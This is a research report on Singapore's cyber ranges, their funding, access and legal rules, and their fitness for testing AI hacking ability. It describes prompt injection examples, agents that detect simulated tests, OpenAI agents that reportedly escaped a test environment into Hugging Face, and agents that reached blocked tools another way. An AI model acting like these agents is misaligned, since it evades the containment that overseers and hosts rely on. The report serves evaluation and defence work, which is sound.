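The exercises may make defenders better, but no published measure shows that they do. In its accounts of the first four exercises, MINDEF counted people, organisations, replicas and days of training. It did not report how many attacks the defenders stopped, how long they took to notice an intruder or how quickly they restored a service. The number of organisations rose from 17 in 2022 to 35 in 2025, which suggests that companies and agencies find the exercise worth their time, or feel that they can't refuse an invitation from the authorities.

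Officials have emphasised a different benefit, that people from different agencies learn to work together. This is plausible, because an engineer at a power company who has spent a week with someone from CSA will know whom to call during a real attack. But cooperation is even harder to measure than technical skill.

Nato published a little more about its exercise in 2026. The Irish Times described a live map in Tallinn on which each team's dot turned red when hackers crippled its virtual energy grid. A similar map at CIDeX would at least allow comparisons between teams, though it wouldn't show improvement from year to year because the scenarios and participants change. If CIDeX teams had their grids crippled more often in 2026 than in 2025, the AI agents would be the most likely explanation.

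The course before the exercise offers a cleaner test. The organisers could prepare two short attacks, A and B. Half of the teams would face A before the course and B after it, and the other half would do the reverse. If the first group took 100 minutes to detect A and 60 to detect B, and the second took 80 minutes for B and 70 for A, the average would fall from 90 minutes to 65. This improvement couldn't come from one attack being easier, because each attack appears once before the course and once after it. Some of it could still come from practice with the first attack, so the organisers would also need a few teams that took both tests without the course. With about 35 organisations, such a trial could detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

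The UNC3886 case doesn't show whether the training works either. Singtel and M1 have taken part in CIDeX since 2022 and StarHub since 2023. The group attacked all three, but the damage was limited. The training may have helped limit it, but so may the operators' own security teams, or the attackers may have run out of time.

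## Who funds and governs the facilities, and how do foreign users get access?

Most of the money for the university laboratories comes from Singapore's national research budget, and the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) now has the most influence over how they spend it. Foreign users can rent SUTD's replicas of water, power and ship systems at published prices. NCL and the armed forces' range don't seem to advertise anything comparable.

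### Who pays and who decides

The government started the National Cybersecurity R&D Programme with S$130 million in 2013 and added S$60 million in 2016. The earlier grants to NCL and iTrust came from the National Research Foundation.

CSA has since taken over distributing much of the money. In 2023 it renewed iTrust's main research programme for three years with a S$14.4 million grant (iTrust, 2023). The S$62 million for the programme office at NTU also came from the national research plan. CSA gave that office the job of running grant competitions and coordinating the research of iTrust, NCL and NiCE.

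The S$14.4 million grant is for technology that companies can adopt quickly in electric power, shipping, water and the internet of things. iTrust agreed the goals with the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF), the water agency PUB, the Maritime and Port Authority (MPA), a power company and several others. Most of the planned work is defensive, such as detecting attacks and managing software updates, but the shipping part includes "automated exploit creation", or software that writes attacks. Measuring how well somebody else's AI can hack would be new for iTrust, and CSA would probably have to agree to pay for it.

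CSA also chairs iTrust's board through Stanley Tsang, a senior engineer at the agency, according to iTrust. The other government members come from the government's technology agency (GovTech) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and has two seats. The university members are senior academics from SUTD, NTU and NUS.

None of the board's government members comes from MINDEF, which is a little surprising given the ministry's role at iTrust. According to Kaspersky, it co-founded the centre and helped pay for SWaT. The country's Chief Defence Scientist commissioned the plant, and in September 2021 the ministry signed a further agreement with SUTD to deepen the partnership. The military therefore has influence at iTrust as a partner and customer.

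Foreigners have a small role through an international panel that advises the national research programme on strategy. Its members visited iTrust in April 2023. They included a cybersecurity strategist from the Japanese telecoms company NTT, the director of a cyber research centre at Tel Aviv University, and Singapore's Chief Defence Scientist.

The host universities and the armed forces run their own facilities, with CSA as a partner in NiCE. It is less clear who owns the equipment, especially for the ship replica, MariOT. iTrust (2025) describes itself as MariOT's host, but a headline on its news page calls the replica a training facility commissioned by MPA, the port authority. A foreign user with an unusual request for MariOT may therefore need approval from both iTrust and MPA.

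None of the facilities seems to publish an annual budget. Adding up the grants doesn't give one, because they cover different periods and mix construction, salaries and running costs. This makes it hard to estimate what a permanent testing service would cost.

### CyberSG Labs and NiCE

CyberSG Labs seems to be a name for cooperation between existing laboratories rather than an organisation with its own staff and budget. iTrust's overview lists only iTrust and NCL as members, but its newsletter for early 2026 also includes NiCE.

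That newsletter describes the most recent attempt to bring the three closer together. On 12 March 2026 they met CSA at NTU, presented their strengths to one another and drafted areas for collaboration in "their next phase of R&D". According to iTrust, they planned a second, more detailed session to turn the draft into a proposal for CSA. The three-year grant from 2023 was about to run out, which may explain the timing.

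iTrust didn't name the areas, and CSA does not seem to have announced a decision. The proposal could include tests of AI hacking ability, but nothing in iTrust's account suggests that it does. It is still the most obvious place to put such an idea, because the three laboratories and their main funder were already discussing what to do next.

NiCE would bring experience of formal evaluation, which the other two mostly lack. Manufacturers can rent NiCE's equipment to prepare hardware or software for one of two CSA schemes. The Common Criteria Scheme, which began in 2019, certifies products under an international standard. The Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, rates consumer devices such as internet cameras at one of four security levels. By the end of April 2022, manufacturers had submitted more than 200 products for labelling and 20 for the more demanding certification,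 according to CSA.

NiCE also works with the Singapore Accreditation Council, which checks whether private testing companies are competent, so a customer can have some confidence in a test report without knowing who wrote it. A foreign government would want the same assurance about an AI test, but the schemes wouldn't transfer easily. Under CSA's CLS-Ready initiative, an evaluator can test a camera's chip once and then skip that part in every camera that contains the chip. An AI agent may behave quite differently after a small change to its instructions or tools, so an evaluator could reuse much less of its earlier results.

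Access to the National Integrated Centre for Evaluation (NiCE) appears simple. User membership is free and lets members book equipment. Members also join a professional community of people who test and certify products.

### What the law requires of a user

Under Singapore's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to knowingly make a computer do something in order to access programs or data without authority. Changing data, intercepting messages and blocking the use of a computer without authority are also offences. A person has authority if whoever controls access to the computer has agreed, so the terms of a booking are important. For example, sending a false water level to SWaT's controller may be a crime if iTrust hasn't agreed to it.

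The act also applies to people abroad if the computer they attack is in Singapore. It therefore covers remote users of a testbed as well as those on site, though arresting someone abroad would be harder.

Shared computing facilities remind their users of this. For example, the National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC), which is not a cyber range, warns in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2022) that unauthorised access or inappropriate use may breach the act, and it requires users to cooperate with any investigation.

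A second law, the Cybersecurity Act, requires a licence to sell penetration testing, which means searching a computer system for weaknesses and breaking through its defences to find out how secure it is. CSA has enforced the requirement since April 2022. It applies to a company that charges a bank to attack its network, but probably not to a researcher who attacks a rented testbed for his own study.

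A paid test of an AI agent is harder to classify. The tester arranges a break-in, but the customer wants to measure the agent's skill, not the security of the practice network. On the more natural reading, this isn't penetration testing in the legal sense. But the break-in itself fits the definition fairly well, so a commercial tester would be wise to ask CSA before starting.

The same act requires owners of critical information infrastructure to report incidents and carry out audits, among other duties. SUTD's replicas don't supply anyone with water or electricity, so these duties presumably don't apply to them.

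Export controls could also matter. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers electronic transfers as well as physical shipments. Singapore's list of controlled items largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries on exports of weapons and technology with military uses. The list includes software for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", roughly software that gets around a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run.

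iTrust's recordings of water levels are very unlikely to count. Its attack tools are a closer case. iTrust (2022) described Attack Desk, a library of about 20 ready-made attacks on the water plants and their digital twin, to which an intern had added another 60. Most of these probably send false commands in the plant's own protocol, which doesn't fit the definition very well. An AI agent with a set of general hacking tools fits it better. Foreign testers who wanted to bring such an agent to Singapore would have to check the export rules at home, and might need a Singaporean permit to send an improved version back.

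### AI agents as users

The public rules for the replicas cover people and organisations. iTrust's pages on booking and remote access don't mention AI agents, so any rules for them would have to be in the booking terms and conditions or a separate agreement. CSA has published an addendum on securing agentic AI, according to The Straits Times' *Tech leaders, govt officials urged to be candid about cybersecurity issues*. The addendum advises organisations on securing the agents they use, which is a different problem from deciding when an agent may attack a shared laboratory.

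Suppose a foreign company rents SWaT and gives an agent the login details. The company has permission to use the plant, but that permission may not cover everything the agent tries. If the agent leaves the plant's network and breaks into another university computer, the access is clearly unauthorised. It is less clear who has committed an offence, because the Computer Misuse Act punishes a person who acts knowingly, and the company's staff may not have known what the agent was doing. The victim could still sue for damages.

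In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI had not intended this. The company running such a test and the laboratory hosting it would need to agree in advance on who watches the agent, who can stop it and who pays for any damage. iTrust could write these terms itself without waiting for a new law.

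### Renting a water plant

iTrust says that researchers, companies and government agencies may use its replicas for research, training, exercises and testing products. iTrust's *A one-of-a-kind garden of testbeds* offers them to "SUTD and its partners across the world", while iTrust's *Remote access* opens three of them to "all researchers, government organisations and industry". It is therefore a little unclear whether a stranger can simply book a plant or has to become a partner first.

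The prices below are in Singapore dollars before tax and come from iTrust's *Rental costs of the testbeds and training platforms* (2025). "IoT" is a replica for testing internet-connected devices, and the training skid is a small portable set of industrial controllers.

| User | SWaT | WADI | EPIC | IoT | MariOT | Training skid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 445 | 349 | 568 | 208 | 892 | 145 |
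| Industry collaborators | 411 | 323 | 524 | 192 | 823 | 134 |
| Research and education institutes, government agencies | 377 | 296 | 481 | 176 | 754 | 122 |
| SUTD | 343 | 269 | 437 | 160 | 686 | 111 |

The price groups don't depend on nationality, so a foreign university should pay the same as a Singaporean one. A university pays only about 15% less than a company for SWaT, and even SUTD's own staff pay only 23% less.

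iTrust doesn't state whether these prices are per hour or per day. Remote use costs 20% extra, so a foreign university that wanted both water plants and the power plant would pay (377 + 296 + 481) × 1.2, or about S$1,385. Most research groups could afford a week of experiments if that is the daily price, but if it is hourly, an eight-hour day would cost about S$11,000. iTrust had just lowered its prices when it published this list, possibly because the old ones were discouraging customers.

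On-site users have to book at least two days ahead, although iTrust accepts urgent requests by e-mail. Its engineers can help install software and set up virtual machines. Anyone who wanted to run an AI agent next to the plant would need such help.

Remote users have to book at least two weeks ahead so that engineers can set up the connection and login details. Users then connect directly to the plant's control network through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection over the internet, and can reach the PLCs, the remote terminal units and the operator's screens. iTrust introduced this service in early 2022 for SWaT, WADI and EPIC, and doesn't list it for MariOT.

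The remote user thus starts inside the control network, without first having to get past a firewall or take over an office computer, so this standard service isn't enough to test a complete intrusion. An agent that connects remotely could run on a computer in the user's own country. iTrust could cut the connection to the plant, but it would have no control over what else that computer could reach.

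Remote access is available only during Singapore office hours. If these are 9am to 6pm, they correspond in winter to 1am to 10am in London and 8pm to 5am in New York, which might be inconvenient for people supervising an AI agent from either city. The limit also makes long experiments harder, because SWaT needs up to six hours to fill from empty. Unless iTrust fills the tanks beforehand, a remote user could spend most of the day waiting for them to fill.

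Datasets are much easier to get. iTrust provides them free to anyone who requests them on its website. By early 2022 it had counted more than 6,000 requests from over 2,000 organisations in 70 countries. Its count around the end of 2020 was only 1,029, so iTrust may have changed how it counts requests.

Some foreign institutions have signed longer agreements. In March 2026 iTrust and the UK's National Edge Artificial Intelligence Hub began a partnership on the security of AI devices in industrial systems. iTrust also has an agreement with Tallinn University of Technology, whose maritime academy it visited in September 2025 to review their joint research. iTrust (2026) also reported an agreement on maritime cybersecurity among several universities and the port authorities of Singapore and Hamburg. iTrust describes the topics and visits involved in these partnerships but does not say whether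 the partners can use the replicas, or at what price.

NCL is harder for foreigners to access. It exists to support "the Singapore cybersecurity R&D community" (CSA, 2022), and the scholarships that come with access to it are only for citizens and permanent residents. NCL (2023) reported visits by managers from the telecoms company China Unicom and by a computer scientist from Thailand's Prince of Songkla University, who came to explore the testbed. *GreyHats CTF and Summit 2024* (NCL, 2024) describes a student hacking contest that NCL supported, in which 549 of the 776 teams in the qualifying round were from abroad. But visiting or competing doesn't give anyone an account on the testbed. The most realistic route is probably a joint project with a researcher at NUS.

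### How the SWaT twin got into Locked Shields

The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a Nato-accredited centre in Estonia, organises Locked Shields, the Nato cyber exercise for which NCL once built a railway network. iTrust had been trying since 2018 to get a role in the centre's exercises (iTrust, 2021). iTrust's founding director, Aditya Mathur, described in the early 2026 newsletter how it finally succeeded.

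In late 2020 Mathur gave the centre an online demonstration of his digital twin of SWaT. The lead engineer called it a toy and said it wasn't suitable. Mathur's colleague Siddhant Shrivastava quietly suggested promising a professional interface, so Mathur asked for another month. Shrivastava and a second researcher then built an operator's screen that made the twin look and work much like the real plant.

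At the second demonstration, the lead officer said the twin was "too complex". Mathur was surprised, because nothing important had changed except the screen. Shrivastava then proposed removing the last three of the six treatment stages, and the centre accepted. The simplified plant presumably ended with the ultrafiltration unit.

Mathur told this story five years later in a farewell to Shrivastava, so it may give him a little too much credit. The centre's second objection was reasonable, though, because defenders in a short exercise have many other systems to protect and can't spend days studying a water plant.

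iTrust (2021) reports that the organisers made 22 copies of the twin for the 2021 exercise so each blue team could defend its own. That would have been impossible with the physical plant. The simplification may not have lasted long, because in early 2022 iTrust announced that an international exercise would use all six stages for the first time. iTrust didn't name the exercise, but it was probably Locked Shields.

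For the 2023 exercise, iTrust also built a twin of a gas network in four months by reusing code from its earlier models. The gas twin covers everything from extraction through compression to distribution. According to Mathur, the exercise has continued to use both twins.

In all these years the range seems to have belonged to the organisers, and Singapore contributed software to it. Foreign teams could therefore attack and defend a software twin of a Singaporean water plant without connecting to a computer in Singapore. This arrangement avoids most of the problems with office hours, broken pumps and visitors in a laboratory. But it gives the foreign host control over the test, and the results depend on how well the twin matches the real plant.

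### The demonstration in Georgia

On 22 April 2023, Mathur and Shrivastava demonstrated attacks on the physical SWaT plant in Singapore to an audience in Buford, in the US state of Georgia. The audience of water utilities, engineering firms and manufacturers met at The Water Tower, a centre for innovation in the water industry. Mathur and Shrivastava carried out the attacks with colleagues in Singapore and showed the effects and the alarms on screens. iTrust said this was the first time its researchers had coordinated such attacks between Asia and North America.

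The demonstration shows that people abroad can follow an attack on the plant live. It is weaker evidence that foreign users can get access, because iTrust's own researchers carried out the attacks. Georgia is 12 hours behind Singapore at that time of year, so if the event took place during the day, the team in Singapore was working at night. That would mean iTrust can run the plant outside office hours when it has a good reason.

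The demonstration also had a commercial purpose. SafeKrit, a US company, had licensed AICrit, the attack detector used in the demonstration, and planned to market it in North America. iTrust was considering setting up its own laboratory at The Water Tower. Foreign red teams in iTrust's yearly contest have used the replicas more directly than anyone in the Buford audience did.

### Defence Cyber Marvel and the ASEAN exercise

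It is less clear whose range the British used for Defence Cyber Marvel, the large exercise Singapore hosted in February 2026. The British Army Cyber Association ran the exercise, with 36 teams from 70 organisations taking part. Singapore's DIS and the British armed forces formed a joint team to defend critical infrastructure, government networks and company systems against simulated attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Multinational cyberdefence exercise held in Singapore for first time, 29 countries involved* (2026).

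Neither that article nor the UK government's *UK to lead multinational cyber defence exercise from Singapore* (2026) names the range. The exercise took place in Estonia in 2024 and South Korea in 2025, so the organisers probably used a virtual range that doesn't depend on the host country. The exercise included industrial control systems, but 36 teams couldn't each have had a physical plant like SWaT, so these were most likely virtual too. Singapore may have provided little more than the venue, the local organisation and half of one team. The exercise therefore doesn't prove that CyTEC can host 2,500 people.

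Singapore also plans to host the first Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) Regional Cyber Exercise alongside the fifth Digital Defence Symposium, according to CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026). The government doesn't seem to have named a range for this exercise either. The upgraded CyTEC is the obvious candidate, because MINDEF wants overseas partners to connect to it. If the ministry uses it, the exercise would be the first clear case of a group of foreign governments working on Singapore's own military range.

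## What does Singapore's AI assurance work test, and does it cover hacking ability?

Singapore's AI assurance bodies mainly test whether AI applications work safely and protect the data they handle. They have published very little on how well an AI system can break into a network. Measuring that takes a cyber range and people who know how to test AI systems, which Singapore has in separate institutions.

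### Who does what

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) tests AI systems and represents the country in an international network of such institutes. Its best-documented tests were joint projects with other governments.

Companies deal more with the regulator IMDA and with the AI Verify Foundation. On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a starter kit for organisations that want to test AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). It has four steps:

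1. Identify the risks, such as wrong or unauthorised actions.
2. Design realistic tests.
3. Analyse the logs.
4. Keep monitoring the agent and test it again.

Testers who follow the kit examine an agent's reasoning and every action it took, as well as the result. For example, an agent might pay a supplier the right amount but open the whole company's salary records while doing so. A tester who checked only the payment would miss this. To develop the kit, IMDA consulted more than 20 companies and drew on the Singapore AISI's tests and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme in which specialist firms test companies' AI applications.

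A company that doesn't want to do its own testing can hire an accredited firm. The AI Verify Foundation named the first five in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Its accreditation programme assesses firms on their technical skill, track record, ability to deliver and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has shown competence. The programme accredits firms to test the safety and reliability of generative AI applications, so accreditation doesn't show that a firm can measure hacking ability.

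### Reliable, attackable or able to attack

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers' e-mails. The bank needs to know whether the agent is reliable, for instance whether it sends each statement to the right customer. It also needs to know whether someone can attack the agent. A fraudster might send an e-mail with a hidden instruction to forward another customer's statement, which is called prompt injection. People outside the bank worry instead about how far the same model would get if someone gave it hacking tools and told it to break into another bank.

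A model can be reliable and hard to trick and also excellent at hacking, so a good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. The tests also need different equipment. The bank can use invented customers to test its own application for reliability and resistance to tricks, but a test of hacking ability requires computers for the model to attack.

The starter kit and the accreditation programme are mostly about reliability. The Singapore AISI has also looked at leaks from other people's applications. In its 2026 red teaming challenge, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries searched for such leaks in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's web page on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The participants found inconsistent security and weak protection in several languages.

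### The joint test of leaks and fraud

The international network's third joint test covered all three questions, but Singapore led only the strand on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, while the UK led the one on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, list the other participants as Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank models, and kept the models' names secret. The full report came out in January 2026, but *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates from July 2025, so the models are at least that old.

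In Singapore's strand, Model A was a larger, closed model and Model B was a smaller one that anyone can download. Each was tested on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Most tasks came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The Singapore AISI ran the tests on a software platform called Moonshot. The agents' tools were fake, so a tool for transferring money moved no real money.

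| Type of task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants something harmful | Get someone else's chat history | The agent refuses |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | Read a file that also orders the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | The malicious instruction fails, and the agent doesn't refuse the user's request |
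| The request is harmless but easy to handle badly | Post tweets from a file in which one tweet contains a password | The agent does the job without causing harm, or asks for clarification |

The tasks with a harmful user come closest to testing whether an AI system can attack others. But they measure whether the agent refuses to help a criminal, and a model that refuses may still be very capable of hacking.

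Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. The rates varied by language, from about 33% to 57% for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. They were slightly higher in English overall, but Model B did better in French than in English. In an earlier joint test of conversation only, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The models and topics were different, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

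Some of these failures show a lack of skill rather than a lack of safety. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Canada's testers found that when agents went along with a harmful task, they often finished it in English but only half of it in Farsi, because they had trouble using the translated tools. The testers therefore expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improved. Agents also sometimes resisted a malicious instruction by accident, because they read it as ordinary text.

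The fake tools also caused problems. One imitated search on GitHub, the code-sharing site, but didn't accept a common search command, so agents that searched as they would on the real site got errors. In at least seven English tasks, an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. One made up a false identity as instructed, then advised using such simulations ethically. An agent that detects a test may behave differently outside it, which would also be a concern for tests on a range.

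Two more models, C and D, judged the agents' behaviour, and then people did. Model C disagreed with the human verdict in about 23% of cases and Model D in 28%, usually because the models were too lenient. In one case, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. An intrusion test should need fewer such judgements, because testers can check whether the agent has obtained the target file.

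The participants did not have equal control over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Kenya supplied tasks, translations and analysis, but Singapore ran the tasks. France and South Korea also ran variations of their own, while the records show no runs by Kenya and no authority for it to order more. This division of labour was partly sensible, but Kenya had to rely on Singapore for the raw results, which would be a bigger problem in a test of something as sensitive as hacking.

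According to Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*, the exercise aims to start developing a common approach to multilingual safety testing. This focus suits a country with four official languages, but it has little to do with breaking into networks.

### The cybersecurity strand

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. Seah and colleagues don't list Singapore as running the tests or helping to analyse them.

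The testers gave two open models, E and F, puzzles from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a "flag", a short piece of text hidden behind a security flaw or a code. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, while Intercode has 79 that turned out to be much easier. The agents could run system commands and Python programs. They had ten attempts at each puzzle, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

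In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and Model F in 56.5%. On Cybench, they managed only 10.5% and 8.2%. The choice of puzzles therefore changed the score by a factor of more than six, far more than the choice of model. The testers also changed the settings one at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More random output (a higher "temperature", from 0.55 to 1.15) | Model E's Intercode score fell by 39%, and Model F's changed much less |
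| Ten attempts per puzzle instead of five | Hardly any more precision |
| Up to 5 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
| No tool for system commands, or no tool for Python | No significant effect on success, but far more tokens used |

The report's list of key findings seems to have the temperature result the wrong way round. It lists Model F as the one whose accuracy fell, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this, but the detailed statistics point to Model E.

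The extra tokens didn't help because Model E used them badly. It reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, often after repeating the same plan. Model F tended to give up early. Seah and colleagues warn that better models might make good use of a larger budget, so a low limit could make them look weaker than they are. They recommend trying several limits on a comparable model before the main test.

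The models' success also varied between attempts at the same puzzle. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and Model F did so with 45. An average score doesn't show this variation or how much repeated attempts can help. For example, an agent with a 20% chance of success in each independent attempt would average 20%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can try again unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure alerts the defenders.

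Faulty test environments caused some of the agents' failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle required a file from the internet that the agents couldn't reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. The instructions for another named the wrong file, which caused four failures out of ten. Kumar and Lim had similar trouble at NCL when their malware couldn't reach an outside server. Before testing an agent on a range, the engineers would have to check that a way through the network exists.

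When the testers removed the Python tool, the agents started Python with a system command, because the program was still installed. Without the command tool, they ran system commands from inside Python. To contain an agent, an operator therefore has to block forbidden actions on the computer itself, as well as removing the tools for them.

The puzzles test only part of hacking. An intruder also has to choose targets, move between machines and perhaps hide from defenders. The strand is therefore much more useful as a guide to measurement than as evidence of how dangerous AI agents are. It covered only two models, both openly available and from mid-2025 or earlier.

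### The test with South Korea

In 2026 the Singapore AISI ran another test with its Korean counterpart, this time without an attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three models 12 everyday tasks, such as processing a refund or booking a flight. In one task, the agent has to send another company a summary of their last meeting. The meeting notes also mention that the agent's own company may sue the other company, and the agent must tell only its colleagues about that.

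The researchers looked for five kinds of mistake: failing to notice that data is sensitive, sending it to the wrong people, breaking company rules, using more data than necessary, and opening systems unrelated to the task. A fourth model scored each run with a list of yes-or-no questions. If an agent never sent the e-mail, the question about whether it leaked anything didn't count, so agents got no credit for safety when they had merely failed to do the task.

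Each institute designed six tasks and built its own test environment, and both ran all 12 tasks. No model was fully correct and fully safe on all of them. On the six Singaporean tasks, Model B was both correct and safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment but only 35% in South Korea's. Nearly all its runs were safe in both environments, so the difference came from correctness. The two teams planned the test together and still got such different scores for office work, so a model's hacking score on one country's range may not match its score on another's.

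### The Singapore Consensus on agents and hacking

Singapore has also helped set the international research agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. In it, Casper and Mindermann (2026) write that new models have abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They expect similar attack skills to spread within months, partly through models that anyone can download.

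Their priorities include harder tests of AI hacking ability, a better understanding of how attackers might use AI, and quicker repairs to critical infrastructure. They also want testers to retrain open models for harmful purposes, to see what a criminal could do with them.

Casper and Mindermann point out that a test can only establish a minimum for the harm a model could do, because the testers may not have found the best way to use it. One remedy is to test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. They also ask testers to report the exact version of the system, the environment, the instructions and the definition of success. MINDEF disclosed almost none of this about the AI agents at CIDeX.

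Another proposal is for secure facilities where testers and developers don't have to trust each other completely. The tester could examine a model without being able to copy it, and the developer wouldn't learn exactly which tests the tester ran. This would suit a cyber range well, because a developer who knew the network's layout could train a model to get through it.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege, human oversight and interruptibility. They are meant for organisations that build or use agents, but some apply equally to an agent acting as the attacker on a range. Under least privilege, the agent would get only the access it needs for the test, and interruptibility means somebody can stop it.

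The Consensus doesn't commit Singapore to building anything. Its contributors explicitly call it a scientific document, not a policy one.

### What Singapore does about attack ability

The government's interest in AI hacking is mostly defensive. Under its cybersecurity strategy of October 2026, it expects to gradually use the best available AI models across national cyber defence. Someone has to compare models to find the best one, and finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. This suggests that the comparison would also test hacking ability, but that is an inference, as CNA did not report a plan to measure models' hacking ability or to share such results with other countries.

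IMDA's new Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce (FAIRS) is also about defence. It brings together more than 20 experts and industry leaders from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI. According to CNA, they will look for ways to respond faster, strengthen critical systems and share information about new attack techniques. They will also study how to divide networks into sections so that a single flaw can't disrupt everything. They expect to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027. The guidelines would be better if FAIRS knew how quickly an AI agent can cross from one section to another, which a range could measure.

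GovTech uses an AI tool to run simulated attacks on government systems, but this tests the systems and not the AI. If the tool finds no flaw in a tax database, the database may be secure or the tool may be weak. GovTech could find out how good the tool is by trying it on a practice network with, for example, 20 planted flaws. If it found 14, the agency would know that the tool misses about 30% of flaws of that kind. GovTech and CSA say they are considering the tool's effectiveness before extending its use, but they declined to give The Straits Times any details.

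A private company has come closest to an AI intrusion test. In August 2026 Ensign InfoSecurity, which is helping iTrust turn its attack detectors into a product, released a study of ten leading models, some from OpenAI and Anthropic. All ten broke into the test system, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, but Ensign called this step trivial. At least half had trouble consistently stealing login details and moving between systems. These later stages show much better what an intruder could do to a company.

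The newspaper's short account doesn't describe the test network or give the number of attempts, so it is hard to tell how much the result depends on either. Ensign also sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that AI attackers get in easily but can still be stopped, though the finding may well be true.

The same article describes a study by Horizon3, an American security company. The study found that 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as files with fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Horizon3 also has a commercial interest, as does the Singaporean state, whose investment arm EDBI owns part of the company. But Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, said it had dealt with a case in which a human attacker used AI to breach a company's network in under ten hours, and estimated that several people would have needed about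 two weeks. AI agents may therefore be unreliable on average but still very useful to an attacker who picks the right one.

### Is the Singapore AISI connected to a range?

None of these accounts mentions an agreement that lets the Singapore AISI use a cyber range or test models before release. In the test with South Korea, it accessed the models over the internet through APIs. Unannounced agreements may exist, particularly if they involve the armed forces or a model that a company wants to keep secret.

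The Singapore AISI has a link to one possible partner, iTrust, through IMDA. The Consensus lists at least three contributors to the joint test, including Lee Wan Sie, as IMDA staff, and IMDA sits on iTrust's board. Australia's government drew on researchers from the national science agency's Data61, a university institute and several outside organisations for the joint test. The Singapore AISI could bring in engineers from NCL and iTrust in the same way, although somebody would still have to persuade an AI company to provide the models.

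## Could these facilities run a sound test of an AI system's ability to break into networks?

The facilities could not host a sound test as they stand, but NCL and the digital twins probably could after some months of preparation. The physical plants are too slow for most of the runs, though they would be useful for checking the last steps of an attack. Too little is public about the armed forces' range to judge it.

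A sound test needs:

- isolation from live systems, because an agent may attack anything it can reach
- a realistic network with active defenders, since an undefended one makes the intruder look better than he is
- full logs of the agent's commands and the network's traffic, so that testers can see how it succeeded and whether it cheated
- a fast reset, so that one run neither helps nor hinders the next
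- many repeated runs, because a single success may be luck
- a layout that is absent from the model's training data, or the test may measure memory
- scoring by steps, because most runs end somewhere between complete failure and complete success
- a human baseline, since a break-in that takes an expert an hour means less than one that takes him a week
- secure access to the model without its usual refusals, which would otherwise hide what it can do

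The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published the most useful tests to compare with this list, and even they fall short on several points.

### Three British ranges

UK AISI started with short hacking puzzles and moved on to ranges because the puzzles left out too much. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) notes that solutions to public puzzles are on the internet, nearly all the target computers run Linux, and agents rarely have to avoid monitoring. Ghanem also found the existing ranges he had seen unsuitable. Many train people, often by demonstrating one flaw at a time, and leave out the dead ends that an intruder meets on a company's network. Singapore's ranges mainly serve training and research, so they may also need rebuilding before they can test AI systems well.

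Nobody defends the network in either British range. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The agent starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

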